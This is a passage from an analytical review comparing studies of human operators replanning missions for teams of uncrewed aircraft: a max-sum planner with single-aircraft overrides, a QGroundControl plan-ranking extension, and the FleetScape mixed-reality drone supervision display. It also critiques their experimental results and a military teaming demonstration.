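Results from one planner and one interface may reflect their design more than shared replanning in general, so it is useful to compare different designs. *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that operators can override one aircraft at a time. *Extending QGroundControl for automated mission planning of UAVs* (Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho, 2024) adds a planner that returns a ranked list of plans to an open-source ground-control program. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality headset display from which a pilot supervises a fleet of drones inspecting buildings.

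| System | How people change the plan | Level of control | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramchurn and colleagues | One of two operators edits the planner's assignments | Tasks, single aircraft and points along a route | Targets found, tasks completed, mouse clicks, workload and teamwork |
| Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho | The operator adds tasks, sets priorities and picks a plan | The whole team's plan | No user measures; two simulated demonstrations |
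| Xu and colleagues | The pilot redirects a drone or flies it by hand | One drone at a time | Awareness, workload and inspection output |

### When operators can move a single aircraft

Ramchurn and colleagues used a planning algorithm called max-sum, which represents aircraft and tasks as points in a network. These points exchange numerical messages about the value of each possible assignment, and each aircraft then takes the assignment with the highest total. The value depends on travel time, the task's priority and how well the aircraft suits the task.

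If the operator manually assigns an aircraft to a task, the software removes that aircraft's links to every other task and replans the rest. Suppose max-sum sends aircraft A to site X, B to Y and C to Z, with flights of 2, 2 and 3 minutes. The operator wants A at site Y, which is 3 minutes away. B and C can then cover the other two sites in 6 and 3 minutes, or swap sites and take 5 and 7. The planner chooses the first option. The operator's change adds five minutes of flying in total, but the operator doesn't have to work out where to send B and C.

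OPS-USERS has no such control, although many participants wanted it.

Ramchurn and colleagues tested their planner with 40 participants in pairs. One person allocated tasks to six simulated aircraft while the other watched the camera images and labelled targets. Each pair ran four missions of up to ten minutes, two with manual allocation and two with the planner. In one mission of each kind, three of the six aircraft dropped out at unpredictable times.

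| Average per mission | Manual, no drop-outs | Planner, no drop-outs | Manual, drop-outs | Planner, drop-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload score | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The planner cut manual assignments by about 80%, and people used the override about once every two minutes. This suggests that supervisors can have control over individual aircraft without going back to piloting them, at least with six aircraft.

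The planner did not help pairs find more targets. The paper's claim of better performance after drop-outs depends on the number of completed tasks, which averaged 5.9 with the planner and 2.6 without it. This difference fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.052) and was significant only for tasks at a single point on the map (p = 0.041). Results with the planner also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the gap.

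The workload result has a different weakness. The abstract reports lower workload with the planner, but the scores were lower only when aircraft dropped out, and then by about one point. When none dropped out, workload scores were six points higher with the planner. Oddly, people who used the planner reported lower workload when half their aircraft failed than when all six kept flying.

Practice could explain this, because the mission with drop-outs always came straight after the one without them, using the same method. People had already spent up to ten minutes learning how the planner behaved. Ramchurn and colleagues varied the order of the methods but not the order of the two missions. Varying both would have taken twice as many participants. Performance also fell over the session, probably through fatigue, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in targets found came from losing aircraft.

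The interviews are more useful for judging what carries over. Participants complained that the planner didn't know their priorities and didn't avoid areas they had already explored. One watched each new allocation "from the corner of my eye". When people moved one aircraft, they sometimes disliked what the planner did with the others and rearranged those too. OPS-USERS participants had similar complaints about a quite different algorithm, so the mismatch in priorities is probably not specific to CBBA.

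Some operators sent two aircraft to an important area in case one failed. Three of the six aircraft failed during the mission, so any one aircraft had a 50% chance of failing, while the chance that both aircraft in a pair would fail was 20%. Operators could protect the mission this way without the planner calculating the risk, but they gave up another use of the second aircraft.

### Choosing from a ranked list

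Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho's system calculates some risks, such as finishing with little fuel, flying too close to the ground or losing contact with the ground station. It searches for plans that represent different trade-offs instead of combining everything into one score at the start. For example, it could keep both a plan that takes 40 minutes and 30 kg of fuel and one that takes 50 minutes and 20 kg. It would discard a plan that takes 55 minutes and 25 kg, because the 50-minute plan is faster and uses less fuel.

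The software then ranks the surviving plans by the operator's priorities and removes near-duplicates. The operator can give each of twelve quantities one of five levels of importance, a much finer choice than the on/off controls in OPS-USERS. The operator can also require that one task come before another or that the same aircraft do both, which OPS-USERS had no direct way to express.

To replan during a mission, the operator adds the new tasks and gives the planner a time limit, usually one or two minutes. The aircraft keep flying during this time, so the planner starts from the state the mission is expected to reach when the time runs out. At 100 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers more than three kilometres in two minutes. If it turns back unexpectedly during that time, the new plan starts from the wrong position.

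In the demonstration, four aircraft had five tasks when two more tasks arrived. The planner returned one plan, which sent out an extra aircraft to monitor an oil leak and rerouted another to take a photograph. The operator could only accept this plan or continue with the old one. A longer search might have found alternatives, but the tasks were urgent.

The wait also limits how far the OPS-USERS findings on replanning rates apply to a system like this. Clare's strong performers replanned about every 30 seconds, which is impossible when each search takes a minute or more. Slow planning would interrupt operators less often, but each proposal would be older by the time they saw it, and mistakes in the task list would take longer to correct.

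When no valid plan exists, the extended QGroundControl lists the constraints that its attempted plans broke most often. This feature would fill a gap in OPS-USERS, which doesn't explain why a what-if assignment fails. In a second demonstration, QGroundControl reported that the aircraft would spend too long outside the ground station's range and that fuel might also run short. The list is only a clue, because fixing the most common problem may expose another.

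Neither demonstration had participants, so they show that the software can replan but not whether people choose well from its list. The designers expect that the operator will usually take the top-ranked plan. If so, a test of those choices would need some missions in which that plan was wrong, like the thunderstorm case that Layton and colleagues gave to airline pilots.

### From five drones to fifteen

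In FleetScape, the drones follow an automatic inspection plan with no approval step. The pilot can intervene by placing new waypoints for one drone or flying it by hand while the others continue. Afterwards, a rerouted drone goes back to inspecting the nearest surface. The pilot sees all this on a "sandtable", a three-dimensional miniature of the site.

An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone. Pilots said they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the movement gentler. The OPS-USERS comparison screen had caused a similar problem by covering the map.

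Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each ran seven-minute simulated missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused the missions to ask the pilots about the drones and the progress of the inspection. The fleet totals below are the published averages multiplied by the number of drones.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
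| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drone status, 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of the situation, but these figures suggest that awareness already suffers at 10. Most of the loss in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone barely changed. The automatic plan apparently kept the drones productive even when the pilot knew less about them. This lower awareness becomes dangerous when a drone needs help, and measuring output alone would not reveal the risk.

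Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones mainly because the site was too small, not because of the pilot. The largest fleet covered about 91% of the site's 532 inspection points, so the extra drones had less left to do, like the OPS-USERS vehicles late in a mission. A test at a larger site would show whether supervision limited output.

Six people are too few to establish a maximum fleet size, and GPS failures also increased with the number of drones. The study didn't compare the sandtable with another interface, so it can't show how much the sandtable helped.

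The pilots' accounts are still useful because they describe what people give up first. With a small fleet, one pilot changed waypoints so that the drones finished smaller buildings early. With a large fleet, the same pilot concentrated on safety and had little attention left for improving the plan. Another pilot instead placed waypoints before take-off, because they expected more trouble later without them. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for instance by building, so that a pilot could control each group as a unit.

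Grouping would bring FleetScape closer to OPS-USERS, and simple arithmetic supports the idea. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention for every 100 seconds it works, ten drones fill the pilot's time. An operator who approves a list of tasks for the whole team can review it in the same few seconds for four vehicles or fifteen, provided the list stays the same length. In practice, more vehicles find more targets and suffer more failures, so the list would grow, and control by task would slow the growth in workload but not stop it.

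### Quiet missions, trained operators and better planners

A patrol may last for hours with nothing to approve. Clare built and tested CHAS on missions with medium to high workload and says that it would need new tests, and possibly changes, for long periods of watching. Even in the ten-minute missions that Ramchurn and colleagues ran, the people watching the camera images often called their job boring. They turned to helping their partners with the plan, which detracted from their search for targets.

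It is risky to apply advice about prompts in busy missions to quiet ones. An occasional prompt about something real might help an operator who has watched an empty sea for two hours. Prompts meant only to keep operators busy would probably teach them to ignore prompts.

Training should help most with speed, since military operators who used the system every week would presumably learn to review plans as quickly as Clare's strong performers did. Clare also used CHAS to simulate operators who tolerate different amounts of work. The best rate was about 4.5 interventions every two minutes for those who became overloaded at 50% utilization and about 6 for those who coped up to 90%, though the extra interventions improved performance only slightly. If this is right, one prompt rate could suit a wide range of operators, but the prediction depends on the overload curve, which Clare's experiments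 barely tested.

Training may also change how much risk people accept. In the FleetScape study, most professional pilots thought five drones was a realistic number for actual flights, while some amateurs preferred fifteen because that many drones covered more of the site. One licensed pilot called ten "pushing it" and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. The OPS-USERS participants were mostly students with no aircraft to lose, and Clare says it is an open question whether their results would hold when expensive vehicles and possibly lives were at stake. Professionals might check plans more carefully and so replan less often, even if they reviewed each plan faster.

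A faster planner would help the QGroundControl system much more than OPS-USERS, where plans already wait for the operator. Better plans would change both systems, because people would have less to correct. CHAS assumes that the automation's search is far from optimal, and Clare accepts that human intervention would be unnecessary where software can find nearly optimal schedules.

This applies only to goals represented in the software. Even a planner that searched perfectly could send an aircraft to the bridge after the ferry had passed if nobody had entered the ferry into the system. With better planners, operators would probably spend less time on search tasks that repair poor routes and more on priorities, deadlines and news from outside the system. Experiments in which the best operators are those who request the most searches would then be a poor guide to hiring.

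### What a military flight demonstration establishes

Companies and governments often announce that one person can direct several uncrewed aircraft, but directing them may not include replanning. Shephard's *BAE Systems and US DoD announce MUM-T success* describes a flight test of manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, by the British defence company BAE Systems and the US Department of Defense. Several uncrewed aircraft and one crewed aircraft carried out a mission with real sensors. The uncrewed aircraft developed and executed their tactics autonomously, while the pilot used an interface to monitor progress and interact with them.

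The test therefore demonstrated planning by a team of aircraft in flight while one person watched. "Interact" could mean approving a revised plan, setting a goal or asking for a status report, and these put very different demands on a pilot. To demonstrate shared replanning, a trial would have to record an unexpected event, the proposal that followed, the person's decision and the aircraft changing course as a result. The article states that the technology lets forces add new payloads and aircraft quickly, but a successful mission is not in itself evidence of that.

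The OPS-USERS results would also be a doubtful guide to this pilot's workload. Clare excludes manned-unmanned teaming from the situations that CHAS can model, because the simulated operator sits at a computer away from the mission, while a pilot also has to fly an aircraft. If flying and talking on the radio took 60% of the pilot's time, only 12 seconds in every two minutes would remain before utilization reached 70%. At the speed of Clare's weak group, that is enough time for one search task and one replan.
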